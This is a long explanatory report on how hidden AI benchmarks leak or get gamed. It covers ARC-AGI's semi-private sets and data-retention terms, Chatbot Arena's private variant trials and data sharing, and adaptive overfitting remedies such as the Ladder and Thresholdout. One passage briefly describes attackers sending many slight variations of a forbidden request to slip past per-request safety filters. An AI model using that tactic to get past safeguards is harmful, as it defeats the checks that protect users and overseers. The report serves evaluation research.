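Chollet and colleagues give the sizes of ARC-AGI-2's training set and two hidden sets. Two ARC Prize pages cover other sets: *Claude Opus 5* (2026) lists the public evaluation tasks and the 25 public games, and *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* mentions the 55 semi-private games. The blogger ddxgz puts the total at 135 games, which leaves 55 for the fully private set.

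### What happens in a verified test

The ARC Prize Foundation runs the test itself, under a published policy that an academic panel reviews. It chooses the model and sets how much the model may reason and how long its output may be. Its software sends the semi-private tasks to the developer's API. For ARC-AGI-2, the developer's server receives the example pairs and the new grid and returns the model's answer, which the foundation marks. The correct answer never leaves the foundation. Web search stays off, because a model that looked for help online could leak the task. For ARC-AGI-3, the server receives the game one screen at a time and returns the model's moves.

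Withholding the answers protects ARC-AGI much less than it protects FrontierMath. People need about five minutes for an ARC-AGI-2 task, so one person could write an answer key for all 120 semi-private tasks in about ten hours. The best models also solve more than 90% of them, so a log of their replies would contain most of the answers. The games have a similar weakness because they always react the same way to the same moves, so a record of one successful game is a complete solution that a later model could repeat.

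ARC Prize also sends the questions to the developer more than once. Its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the model's scores at six levels of reasoning effort under two different set-ups, so OpenAI's servers may have received the same games twelve times. Each of these runs cost between about $17,000 and $50,000, although the foundation's policy limits runs to $10,000 each.

To protect the questions, the foundation requires every company whose models it tests to agree to *zero data retention*, a contractual promise not to store a model's inputs and outputs after it has answered. The developer's computers must still read the questions for the model to answer them, and automatic safety filters may screen them as they arrive, but no copy should remain. The foundation cannot inspect the servers to check this. It says it works with the companies to avoid accidental storage, but it acknowledges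 "the possibility of limited leakage over time" and calls the set semi-private for that reason.

### Other defences, and what they can detect

The foundation's second main defence is to replace the test about once a year, which limits how long a leaked question is useful. ARC-AGI-2 appeared in March 2025 and ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. A fourth version should follow in early 2027, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026).

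The policy also has some smaller safeguards. A company that sells access to its own model must earn more than $10 million a month, on the theory that paying customers push it to build models that are good at more than puzzles. The foundation also tells developers not to expect repeated rounds of testing while they improve a model, which discourages validation use. If the foundation finds that someone has targeted its hidden questions, it can remove the results, say so publicly and refuse to test them again.

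The foundation looks for leaks by comparing scores on public and semi-private tasks. Developers can train on the public tasks, so models may score higher on them. If that gap shrinks over time, the semi-private tasks may have leaked as well. But the gap can also shrink because models improve. Many leading models now score 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, which leaves almost no room for a gap.

Chance weakens this check, as it does with FrontierMath's holdout set. Suppose a model can solve 60% of the tasks in each of the two 120-task ARC-AGI-2 evaluation sets without having seen them, and 95% of tasks it has seen. A leak would have to raise the semi-private score by about 12 points to stand out from chance, which would take about 42 leaked tasks, more than a third of the set. If the public tasks had leaked too, both scores would rise and the gap between them might not change. Following many models from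 one company over time would give a better signal than a single comparison, but a leak of ten or twenty tasks could easily go unnoticed.

The same noise affects a rule for outside teams that submit their own systems. The foundation accepts a new ARC-AGI-2 score only if the public and semi-private results are within 3 points of each other. Even without cheating, a system with a true success rate of 90% on both sets would fail this rule by chance about four times in ten.

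### Fable 5 and the 30-day rule

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. On the same day, it began to keep all prompts and outputs of its most capable models for 30 days, even for organisations that previously had zero data retention. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that the company does this because some attacks only become visible across many requests. An attacker might send hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request in the hope that one gets through, and a filter that checks each request separately can miss the pattern. Espionage and extortion campaigns may also look harmless one request at a time.

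The foundation decided not to run its verified tests on these terms. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a June article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reported that the foundation would not submit its hidden questions under the retention rule, but offered to publish results if it could test the model without handing the questions over. Microsoft also objected to the rule. According to InfoQ (2026), it removed Fable 5 from its employees' version of Copilot because the rule conflicted with the company's own standard, but continued to offer the model to customers.

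Anthropic told customers that it would not train on the stored data and would delete it after 30 days unless it needed the data for a safety investigation or had to keep it by law. By default, no employee could read the data. A small group of approved reviewers could do so through a controlled process, for example after an automatic warning, and a log that they could not alter recorded each access.

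The foundation had to trust the developer under either arrangement, since it could verify neither zero retention nor Anthropic's limits. But if the developer stores a copy, someone could steal it, a court could demand it, or an employee could add it to the wrong dataset by mistake. Under zero retention, someone at the company would first have to start recording the questions, which is harder to do by accident.

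The foundation could also have tested Fable 5 through a cloud company. Anthropic says that data from its models on Amazon's and Google's platforms stays with those companies. But both companies train their own models, so another AI developer would still have had a copy of the questions.

Training on the test tasks would have inflated scores far more on ARC-AGI-3 than on ARC-AGI-2. Fable 5 eventually scored 89.2% on ARC-AGI-2. If a later model with the same ability had seen a fifth of the tasks in training and solved 95% of those, its score would have risen by only about 1 point. On ARC-AGI-3, Claude Opus 4.8 had recently set a record with 1.5%. A model with a true score of 2% that had seen a fifth of the games in training and solved 95% of those would have scored about 21%, and the public would have taken this for a breakthrough. Refusing was therefore easier to justify for the new games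 than for the old puzzles. But the foundation also had a reason to treat both alike, because an exception for one company would set a precedent for the others.

### How the matter was settled

The settlement came slowly and is only partly documented. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 altogether on 12 June, attributing this to the US government, and restored it on 1 July with the retention rule still in place (Lutkus, 2026, *If You Work in Law, Healthcare, or Finance, Read This*). After customers complained, Anthropic introduced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards alongside the next version, Fable 5.1. Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention* described the safeguards as the main gain for customers.

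The new system keeps the automatic monitoring but lets customers store the retained data in cloud space they control. Its gradual introduction starts in autumn 2026, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*. Until then, some organisations can use Fable models with zero data retention, but only for a limited time and for internal business applications, and Anthropic can withdraw the option.

The foundation eventually tested Fable 5. ARC Prize's *Results* lists the model at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 89.2% on ARC-AGI-2. The entry gives the model's launch date, 9 June, but not when the foundation ran the tests or on what terms. The foundation's policy still requires zero retention from everyone, so Anthropic probably gave the foundation an exemption, either through the temporary option or by a separate agreement.

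Scores on ARC-AGI-3 took longer. In July, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* cited the foundation's figure of about 20% for "Fable-class" models, but the results page has no ARC-AGI-3 score for Fable 5 or Fable 5.1. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September with a score of 99.9%, the programmer Willison pointed out that Fable 5 had no published result to compare it with. The high cost of running the games may partly explain the missing scores. Fable 5.2, released in November, has scores on all three versions, including 97.72% on ARC-AGI-3. For some months, then, the public could not compare two leading models on the newest test, but the dispute did not shut Anthropic's strongest models out permanently.

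### Safety logs against secret questions

Anthropic and the foundation had reasonable but conflicting demands about the request log. Anthropic needed to keep requests in order to look for patterns across them, but the foundation could not call its questions secret if each test left a copy.

An exemption would work fairly well for a test like ARC-AGI, because the developer knows who is sending the requests and puzzles made of coloured squares are of little use to an attacker. Storing the data under the evaluator's control would also work, because the monitoring could continue without the developer keeping the questions.

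The conflict is harder to settle for tests of dangerous abilities. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model will help with a cyberattack has to send requests that look like the start of one. These are the requests a developer most wants to log, and an attacker could pose as an evaluator to avoid being logged. The questions are also sensitive, so a leak would do harm beyond spoiling the benchmark. An exemption from logging would need careful checks on who receives it and what they send.

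The foundation also relies more on developers' own systems than it used to. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the foundation's standard software, which lets the model keep only the notes it chooses to write. It scored 99.9% with a set-up that uses OpenAI's own tools for long conversations and preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next. The foundation cannot read that reasoning. If the developer's servers hold it during a game, a promise of zero retention must specify exactly when the game ends and the reasoning must be deleted.

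### Training on the format

Even with zero data retention, a developer can practise on similar puzzles, because doing so requires only the public tasks. This is the distributional contamination described in the first section, and ARC-AGI provides unusually good evidence of it.

In December 2024, a preliminary version of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on the semi-private set of ARC-AGI-1, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. GPT-4o had scored 5% earlier that year. In an announcement reproduced by Willison (2024), Chollet said that OpenAI had trained o3 on the public training set. The rules allowed this, since the foundation publishes those tasks so that test takers can learn the format and the basic ideas. But part of the jump may have come from practice rather than better reasoning. To separate the two, someone would have had to test the same model without that training.

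A year later, the foundation found a less direct sign when it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The instructions mentioned grids of digits but not ARC-AGI or colours, yet in its reasoning the model called 3 green and 6 magenta, which matches ARC-AGI's colour code. Chollet and colleagues concluded that ARC data was well represented in the model and that developers were now overfitting to ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, "accidentally or intentionally". They could not tell which, or how much the overfitting had raised the scores.

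The colour code is strong evidence that the model recognised the test, but only weak evidence of deliberate training. The code appears in public material about ARC-AGI, so a model trained on much of the web could have picked it up without any special effort by Google. The model's knowledge of the code also does not suggest that semi-private tasks had leaked.

*ARC-AGI-3* describes how a developer could go further. A model writes new puzzles in the style of the public ones and tries to solve them. A program checks the solutions, and the developer trains the model on the reasoning that led to correct answers. The developer can then repeat the process with the improved model until it has covered millions of puzzles. By then the model has probably practised something close to the hidden tasks, even if the tasks themselves are new to it.

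The foundation's competition shows that the approach helps. NVIDIA's team won in 2025 with a score of 24% on the fully private ARC-AGI-2 tasks, using a small model of 4 billion parameters and large amounts of artificial training data. The team also trained the model further on the examples in each task during the test, so the artificial data accounts for only part of the score.

According to The Decoder, the company Poetiq noted that many language models do much worse on semi-private tasks than on public ones. This gap is consistent with models having memorised the public tasks, but on ARC-AGI-1 the foundation considers the public tasks easier, so some drop would occur even without memorisation.

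### Did the new format help?

The foundation concluded that future hidden sets should differ in kind from anything it publishes. For ARC-AGI-3, it also tried to make the games differ from each other. It checked whether a single program could solve two games and be at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. If so, the games were probably too similar.

The best models scored below 1% when ARC-AGI-3 appeared in March 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol raised the record to 7.8% in July, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% later that month. The foundation attributed Opus 5's lead to better logical reasoning. But Anthropic developed the model after the format became public and could have trained it on similar games.

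A test by another author, Guanghan Ning, gave this suspicion some support. Ning runs Witness, a private set of interactive puzzle games. Opus 5 beat its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on Witness by far less than on ARC-AGI-3, and it did no better than Fable 5 or the Chinese model Kimi K3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before making a move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thought this pattern was consistent with training on games of this kind, though his test could not show what data Anthropic had used.

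Greg Kamradt, who helped create ARC-AGI-3, replied that the weak result on one unusual game might be an isolated failure. Opus 4.8 had also beaten Opus 5 on a few ARC-AGI-3 games despite scoring far lower overall. He is right that single games prove little, but the difference in overall improvement is better evidence. Ning's games do not come from the foundation, so a developer that had practised for ARC-AGI-3 would gain less on them. The difference suggests that Opus 5 had improved at general reasoning and had also become especially good at tests like ARC-AGI-3. A hidden set by the same authors in the same format could not have revealed this difference.

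### Why the safest set excludes the strongest models

The foundation uses the fully private set for a competition on Kaggle, a website that hosts programming contests. Teams submit their whole system, which runs on Kaggle without sending the questions to an outside company, so no developer can log them. Teams can still learn a little from their scores, but the scores they see during the contest come from the semi-private set, while the fully private set determines the final ranking.

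This makes a high score more convincing. On 4 December 2026, the foundation announced that the winner had scored 91.25% on the fully private ARC-AGI-2 tasks, up from 24.03% a year earlier. Leaked questions are very unlikely to explain the result, though practice on similar puzzles could.

Developers of closed models can't take part in the same way without handing over their model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone with a copy of the weights could run the model without paying or remove its safeguards. The weights are worth far more to the company than 120 puzzles are to the foundation, so the foundation sends its questions to the model instead. Models with published weights avoid this problem because an evaluator with enough hardware can download one and run it on its own machines, though the largest are expensive to run.

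The exclusion also keeps the foundation from using its best check for leaks, which is to compare semi-private with fully private scores, as Epoch does with shared and withheld problems. The foundation can make this comparison for open systems, but not for the closed models whose developers have received the questions most often. Doing so for closed models would require running the test somewhere that neither the foundation nor the developer controls, such as at an outside body that keeps the data or in a secure enclave, a protected part of a processor whose contents the machine's owner can't read.

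## Chatbot Arena: private trials and shared user data

Chatbot Arena's users write new questions every day, so it has no fixed set of hidden questions to protect. The website began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, later became a company called LMArena, and is now named Arena. A visitor types a question, receives answers from two unnamed models, and votes for the better answer or declares a tie. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that people had submitted more than 10 million of these comparisons by June 2026.

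This design seems to avoid the leaks that threaten FrontierMath and ARC-AGI, because developers can't memorise questions that nobody has asked yet. But developers still learn from Arena. They can try unreleased versions of a model on Arena's users before choosing which to release, and they receive many of the users' questions and some of the votes.

### From votes to ratings

Arena can't simply rank models by the share of votes they win, because a model that mostly met weak opponents would come out too high. It uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that also suits chess and other games. Each model gets a rating, and the difference between two ratings depends on the chance *p* that the first model beats the second:

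*R*₁ − *R*₂ = 400 · log₁₀(*p* / (1 − *p*)).

Suppose model A wins 640 of 1,000 votes against model B. The odds are 640 to 360, or 1.78 to 1, which puts A 100 points above B. If B beats model C by the same margin, A is 200 points above C. The predicted odds for A against C are 1.78 × 1.78, or about 3.2 to 1, so A should win 76% of the time, even if voters have never compared the two. Arena's software calculates the ratings that best fit all the recorded votes.

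Small rating gaps mean very little. In an example that LMArena's *Arena-Rank* calculates from real votes, 8 points separate the models in fourth and eighth place. The higher-rated model would win about 51% of their contests, and the margins of error of all five models in that range overlap.

### Private trials before Llama 4

In March 2024, LMSYS (2024), the research group that then ran Chatbot Arena, published rules for testing unreleased models. A developer could enter a model under an anonymous label. LMSYS collected votes until the rating settled or the developer withdrew the model, then privately gave the developer the rating and up to 20% of the votes.

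A year later, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) revealed how developers had used this option. It examined records of about 2 million contests between 243 models from 42 developers. Those published records leave out private trials, so the researchers also collected about 5,800 contests from the live site between January and March 2025 and asked the unnamed models who had made them. They traced 27 variants to Meta, which was about to release its Llama 4 models, 10 to Google and none to university laboratories. Meta had another 16 on Arena's separate leaderboard for images.

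These counts are approximate because a model can be wrong about its maker. The period also happened to fall just before a big launch by Meta. Most of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard and had complained that Arena rarely showed one of its models to users. But Arena's published list of the paper's errors did not include the figure of 27.

Arena disputed that it had favoured large companies. It wrote that any developer could test as many variants as its capacity allowed, and that large companies submit more because they build more. Since January 2025 it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. This is good evidence that Arena did not have a simple policy of helping the biggest companies. However, Arena promised only after the criticism to state explicitly that developers could test several variants, so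 a small laboratory could easily have missed an option that Meta used 27 times.

When Meta launched Llama 4, the version on the leaderboard was not the one people could download. Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that the leaderboard version was customised to appeal to human voters (quoted in Willison, 2025). Arena added the downloadable version to the leaderboard and changed its rules.

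### Why the best of many trials scores too high

Suppose a developer enters the same model 27 times under different names, and each copy receives 1,000 votes against equally strong opponents. Each copy should win half its contests, but chance typically moves the result by about 1.6 percentage points, or 11 rating points (one standard error). The highest of the 27 scores will on average be two standard errors, or 22 points, above the true rating. A developer that could publish only this score would gain 22 points without improving the model.

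The size of this bonus depends on the number of trials and the number of votes in each. The figures below apply when the models are identical and the opponents are evenly matched.

| Number of trials | Expected excess of the best score, 1,000 votes each | Expected excess, 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points | 0 points |
| 2 | 6 points | 4 points |
| 10 | 17 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 22 points | 13 points |
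| 50 | 25 points | 14 points |

Singh and colleagues tried this on the real site by entering two identical copies of a small Cohere model. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, and four other models ranked between them. Arena objected that the margins of error overlapped, so the difference was only noise. That is correct, but a developer benefits from noise if it can keep the better of two scores.

The two sides disagreed much more about the size of the effect when the variants differ. Singh and colleagues estimated it by simulation, giving about 100 points for 10 variants in a summary and about 50 points for 20 variants in the main text of the same paper. Arena replied that the researchers had chosen the spread between variants arbitrarily, and that this choice determined the result. Its own simulation, which started from real votes, found a bonus of about 11 points after 50 trials with 3,000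 votes, close to the 14 points in the table.

Most of the disagreement arises because the two sides count different things. *Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena's technical note on the simulation, separates luck from real differences between variants and argues that only luck is a bias. A rough calculation supports this. Suppose the true ratings of 20 variants have a standard deviation of 25 points, and chance adds an error with a standard deviation of 11 points to each trial. The best-scoring variant then appears about 51 points better than the average one, which is near the paper's lower figure. About 43 of those points are real and 8 are luck. So if variants differ this much, most of the winner's lead reflects a real preference among Arena's users.

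But even an 11-point bonus can change the ranking. In the *Arena-Rank* example, it would have moved the eighth-place model up to fourth.

Arena keeps collecting votes after a model's release, which is its best answer to the problem of luck. If 1,000 lucky votes from a trial count alongside 3,000 new ones, a 22-point excess falls to about 5, and it disappears if Arena drops the trial votes. This correction works only if the released model is the same as the tested one. It also takes time, and a new model probably gets most of its publicity in its first days.

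Fresh votes don't remove the advantage of choosing between variants that really differ. A company with 20 trials can release the variant that Arena's users like best, while a company without trials has to guess which one that is. In another simulation by Singh and colleagues, a weaker family of models overtook a stronger one because only the weaker one had private trials. The leaderboard would correctly show which released model voters preferred, but readers might wrongly conclude that the winner's developer builds better models in general.

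In its first public reply, Arena stressed that it publishes only the score of the model a company releases, so nobody can simply report the highest score from testing. Willison was disappointed because a company can still use the scores to choose which model to release and keep the other scores secret. He thought the public could have learned something useful from the hidden scores about how well each company builds models, such as whether Meta had 27 strong variants or one that stood out.

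### How much of the data each developer receives

In private trials, a company that runs its own model for Arena also receives all the questions sent to it, but has to get the votes from Arena. If another company hosts the model, its developer may have to rely on public data or ask Arena for a 20% sample.

Singh and colleagues estimated each developer's share of the data from the number of contests its models took part in. Google had 19.2% and OpenAI had 20.4%. Together with Meta and Anthropic, they had 62.8%. The 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, together had 29.7%, and 41 models classed as fully open-source had another 8.9%. These groups overlap because Meta's Llama models are open-weight. Two developers can also receive the same question, because two models answer each one.

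Arena objected that open models made up 40.9% of the leaderboard's activity, and that the researchers' figure of 8.8% left out models such as Llama and Gemma. The paper's shares for open-weight and fully open-source models add up to 38.6%, which is close to Arena's figure, so the dispute is mainly about which models count as open.

The large shares have several causes:

- **More variants.** Cohere's share of the questions rose from 5.9% with one variant on the site to 19.4% with three.
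- **More frequent selection.** On some days, a single model from Google or OpenAI took part in up to 34% of contests. The highest figure for the small company Reka was 3.3%.
- **Longer stays.** Arena had almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 public models, although it officially listed only 47 as retired. This happened to 80% of proprietary models and to nearly 90% of open ones.

LMArena replied that it shows the best models more often because users enjoy them more, and that the biggest companies often make several of the best. It also said that it favours new models so that their ratings settle faster. Both are sensible ways to run a website, but they give companies already in the lead the most data for improving their next model.

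### What the data is worth

To measure the value of the data, Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a Cohere model with 7 billion parameters. They kept the amount of training the same and changed only the share of examples that came from Arena. The rest came from Cohere's own collection of instructions, mathematics, code and multilingual tasks. They tested each version on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions from Arena users. GPT-4o compared each version's answers with those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

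| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose by 112% in relative terms, while scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell slightly. The researchers concluded that the gains from Arena data do not carry over to other tasks. They thought the experiment probably understated the advantage, because large developers have much more of this data and would tune their training more carefully.

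Arena's main objection was that no people voted in this experiment. The questions came from a fixed list and another language model judged the answers, so the result does not show a 112% gain on the leaderboard. The researchers had chosen ArenaHard because its rankings closely match Arena's (a correlation of 98.6%). But that correlation comes from ordinary models and may not hold for a model trained on this particular kind of question. The improvement in win rate would equal about 200 points on Arena's scale, which seems too much to expect from human voters.

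The MMLU result is also weaker evidence than it looks. A model can learn to write clearer and more helpful answers without learning more chemistry, so it can get better at conversation while its score on a knowledge test stays flat. A better experiment would have asked people outside Arena to compare the three versions on their own questions. It would also have included a version trained on real conversations from another source, to test whether the improvement depended on Arena's data or would have come from any chat data.

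Developers may also gain because some questions recur. Among 197,217 short conversations that Cohere received from Arena, about a fifth were repeats or near-repeats of others. Of the questions asked in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January, or 9% counting near-repeats. If a model had been trained on 9% of next month's questions and won 90% of those contests but only half of the rest, it would win 53.6% overall, which would raise its Arena score by about 25 points. The real effect is probably smaller, because training on a question does not guarantee that voters will prefer the model's answer.

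Even without training on these conversations, a developer can use them to decide how much code or Russian text to include in its training data, or to create similar artificial examples.

### Improvement or gaming?

Arena can argue that practising for its votes differs from practising for an ordinary test, because pleasing users is a large part of what a chatbot is for. If a company learns which of its variants people prefer and releases that one, its customers get a better product. Arena wrote in its reply that a good benchmark should help people find the best model, and that companies and users both gain from early feedback. Companies would compare variants internally anyway, and LMArena explains to its users that private trials let the public take part in the choice.

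This is a strong defence of using the votes to build models, stronger than any a developer could offer for practising on FrontierMath. But it does not justify hiding the results. Only the developer sees how each variant did, even though users see the codenames and cast the votes.

The defence also depends on Arena's users wanting what other people want. Singh and colleagues note that many of them are software developers, who like puzzles and mathematics. In one published sample of 33,000 conversations, dozens of questions were about *Star Trek* and none mentioned Chaucer. Arena also limited questions to 12,000 characters, which rules out long documents. A voter who reads each answer only once may prefer the one that is more confident or better laid out, even if it contains a mistake. Arena publishes a separate ranking that adjusts for style, which suggests that style affects votes.

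The defence fails most clearly for Meta's customised Llama 4 model. Even if voters liked it for good reasons, people who downloaded Llama 4 got a different model. For a model that the company does release, the defence remains unproven until someone checks whether a gain on Arena also shows up with other users.

One proposed remedy is to keep more of the test secret. Truong, Wang and colleagues argue in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* that Arena's fixed, public rating formula invites developers to optimise for it, and that evaluators should protect such formulas and the rules for reporting results too. Hiding the formula would do little against private trials, because a developer that receives 27 ratings can pick the highest without knowing how Arena calculated them. It would also prevent outsiders from checking the ranking. Publishing every trial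 would help more, because readers could take the selection into account. Singh and colleagues recommended this, along with limiting each developer to, for example, three variants at a time.

### The present rules

Arena adopted neither proposal. Its policy, last updated on 30 April 2026, lets every developer test multiple variants before a release, limited only by Arena's capacity. Each trial runs until the rating is stable, which takes at least 1,000 votes, or until the developer withdraws the model. Arena then gives the results to the developer privately. For models that are already public, nobody can stop a test once it begins, and Arena publishes the score.

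Other changes do respond to the criticism. If a developer releases a model after testing it anonymously, Arena marks the score as preliminary until enough fresh votes have come in. In its 2025 reply, Arena planned to do this only when a company tested more than 10 models in parallel, and to require 2,000 fresh votes. The current rule covers every model released after anonymous testing, but it doesn't specify how many fresh votes are needed or whether the old votes still count afterwards. Arena also keeps a public list of retired models. A company that wants a ranking shortly before a release must confirm in writing that it will release the model it tested, and Arena removes the score if the two differ.

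The rules on data have become less precise. LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, which applied in 2025, limited the sample shared with developers of unreleased models to 20% of the votes. LMArena also promised to release all the votes behind the leaderboard to the public from July 2025, though not all the conversations. The 2026 policy specifies neither amount. Under that policy, Arena shares conversation data with developers who test unreleased models, to help them improve those models, and releases "portions" of its data to the public.

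Arena removes personal details before it shares such records, but the developer's server has already received the original questions by then. LMArena's *Privacy Policy* warned that outside AI providers may access and use personal information users share. Users therefore give developers test questions, and sometimes private information, in exchange for free use of the models.

### Developers as customers

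Arena now also sells its feedback. When it became a company, it had not settled on a business model but expected AI companies to want neutral evaluations that would speed up their work. In September 2025 it launched AI Evaluations, a paid service that gives model developers and other businesses detailed analyses of how models perform with Arena's users. Customers pay based on how much they use the service.

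Arena's annualised revenue rose from $30 million around the start of 2026 to $100 million in June. In October, investors put in another $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026). Arena can sell to some of the companies it ranks, a conflict of interest it shares with other firms that sell evaluations.

The paid service also makes it harder to give developers equal access. Even if Arena limited each developer to three private variants, a rich developer could buy more detailed feedback on those three than a university could afford, and use it to decide what to change before the next trial.

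## Repeated scoring: how a hidden test leaks through its results

A developer that never sees a hidden test's questions or answers can still learn about them from its scores. On Chatbot Arena, developers could try several variants of a model and keep the best one. They can gain much more if they use each score to decide what to try next. Researchers have studied this mainly through Kaggle, the contest website that also hosts the ARC-AGI competition.

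### Two leaderboards on Kaggle

In a typical Kaggle contest, competitors receive training examples with the right answers and a test set without answers. They submit predictions for the whole test set, which Kaggle has secretly divided in two. During the contest, Kaggle scores each submission on one part and shows the result on a public leaderboard. At the end, it ranks everyone on the other part to decide who wins.

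The final ranking is necessary because competitors adapt to the public scores. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, showed how someone could climb the public leaderboard without working on the problem at all. Suppose the test consists of yes-or-no questions, and 4,000 of them count towards the public score. The competitor does the following:

1. Submit several hundred lists of random answers.
2. Keep the lists that scored at least 50%.
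3. For each question, take the majority answer among the lists kept, and submit the result.

A list that survives the second step is right on about 50.6% of the public questions, on average. One such list is barely better than guessing, but a majority vote combines the small advantages of all of them. After 500 random submissions, the combined list scores about 58% on the public part. It still scores about 50% on the final part, because none of the scores used to build it depended on those questions.

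| Random lists submitted | Excess score of the best single list | Excess score of the combined list |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.0 points | 3.6 points |
| 500 | 2.4 points | 7.9 points |
| 1,000 | 2.6 points | 11 points |

With *k* submissions and *n* public questions, the excess is roughly 0.225 × √(*k*/*n*). Quadrupling the submissions doubles it, and quadrupling the questions halves it. If the competitor had fixed every list before seeing any score, the error would grow only with √(log *k*/*n*). Even with a million lists, there would be a 95% chance that every score was within 4.7 points of its true value. *The Generic Holdout* gives the same contrast for the number of questions a researcher can safely ask of a dataset. That number can grow exponentially with the dataset's size if the questions don't depend on earlier answers, but only linearly if they do.

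Rounding the scores helps little unless the rounding is very coarse. For 4,000 questions, Kaggle would have had to round to about 1.6 percentage points to interfere with the attack, but it rounded to a thousandth of a point. Publishing the result for each question would be far worse, because a competitor could answer "yes" to everything and read the whole answer key from the results of a single submission.

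The attack depends on guesses that are often right, so it would fail on FrontierMath, where a random whole number is almost always wrong. But a researcher can also overfit to a hidden test by checking each step against it before moving on, as a careful researcher might. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) generated 20,000 examples, each with 10,000 random numbers and a random label. They used half for training and half as a holdout set. A simulated analyst looked for numbers that seemed to predict the label in the training half, checked each one against the holdout half, and combined the 500 best that passed. The resulting model scored over 63% on the holdout set, although no model could truly do better than 50% on random labels.

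### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues proposed a way to let researchers check their work many times without learning much about the holdout set. Their algorithm, Thresholdout, works as follows:

1. The researcher submits a model, and the algorithm computes its scores on the training data and the holdout set.
2. If the two scores differ by less than a threshold, such as 4 points, the researcher receives only the training score.
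3. If they differ by more, the researcher receives the holdout score with a little random noise, and the algorithm deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. Once the budget is used up, the algorithm stops answering.

The algorithm also adds noise to the threshold, so no single item has much influence on any answer. This idea comes from differential privacy, a method for publishing statistics about a group without exposing its members. Most answers reveal only that the two scores are close. The number of checks can therefore grow exponentially with the size of the holdout set, provided the number of answers showing a larger gap grows more slowly than the square of the set's size.

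When Dwork and colleagues repeated their experiment with this algorithm, the false 63% result disappeared. In another version, 20 of the 10,000 numbers did carry some information about the label, and the analyst still found a good model.

An AI evaluator could use the same method with public items in place of the training data. The proof also holds if the first estimate comes from another source, so a developer could submit a forecast of its score and receive a correction only if the forecast was badly wrong.

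But the proven guarantee requires far more items than any AI benchmark has. Suppose an evaluator wants 1,000 answers to be within 4 points of the truth, with 95% confidence and at most ten corrections. By the theorem's formula, the evaluator would need more than 100 million items. The experiment used only 10,000 holdout examples and less noise than the proof requires, so the method can work even where the guarantee doesn't apply. An evaluator with 300 items would still have to rely on experiments rather than the theorem.

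### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's remedy is simpler and needs no random noise. A leaderboard only has to show each competitor's best result, so the organiser can withhold all the others. For each submission, the organiser does the following:

1. Compute the score on the hidden items.
2. Compare it with the competitor's best published score.
3. If the new score is better by more than a set margin, round it to a multiple of the margin and publish it.
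4. Otherwise, show the old score again.

With a margin of 1 point, a competitor whose true results are 70.0, 70.6, 71.2 and 70.9 sees 70, 70, 71 and 71. The competitor can't tell that the second submission was slightly better than the first, or the fourth slightly worse than the third. The published score can rise at most about 100 times, no matter how many submissions there are, and this limits how much competitors can learn from it.

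Blum and Hardt proved that the error of this leaderboard grows no faster than about (log(*kn*)/*n*)^(1/3). On a 4,000-item test, going from 500 to 5,000 submissions raises this bound by about 5% but can roughly triple the error from the random-guess attack. They also proved that no method can guarantee slower growth than √(log *k*/*n*).

Since a suitable margin is hard to choose in advance, they added a version that calculates it from the results. It compares the new and old submissions item by item and requires a gain of at least one standard error. Suppose a new model solves 18 of 300 items that the old one missed but fails 12 that the old one solved. The net gain is 2 percentage points and the margin is about 1.8, so the organiser publishes the new score. If the new model had gained 16 items and lost 14, the old score would stay.

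Blum and Hardt tried this version of the Ladder on 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle contest about photo quality. The ranking was almost the same as Kaggle's, and the differences were not statistically significant. The Ladder's error stayed small under the random-guess attack, while the error of Kaggle's own system grew quickly.

The simplest form of the Ladder assumes that each competitor has one account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) found that the number of test items needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts a competitor holds. This matters because AI companies can submit several models under different names. Blum and Hardt suggested a stricter form that protects each rank on the leaderboard instead of each competitor's score, so it doesn't depend on who owns which account.

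### How much overfitting happened on Kaggle

Few competitors seem to have tried anything like this attack. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) examined 120 Kaggle contests with at least 1,000 submissions each, and compared each submission's public score with its score on the final part of the test. If competitors had overfitted to the public part, their public scores would have kept rising while their final scores levelled off.

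This rarely happened. In a contest to predict which insurance policies customers would buy, competitors made 24,532 submissions. Among the top tenth, public scores were only about 1 point too high. A speech recognition contest had 24,263 submissions and only 3,171 public items, yet the final scores of its leading entries tended to be slightly better than their public ones.

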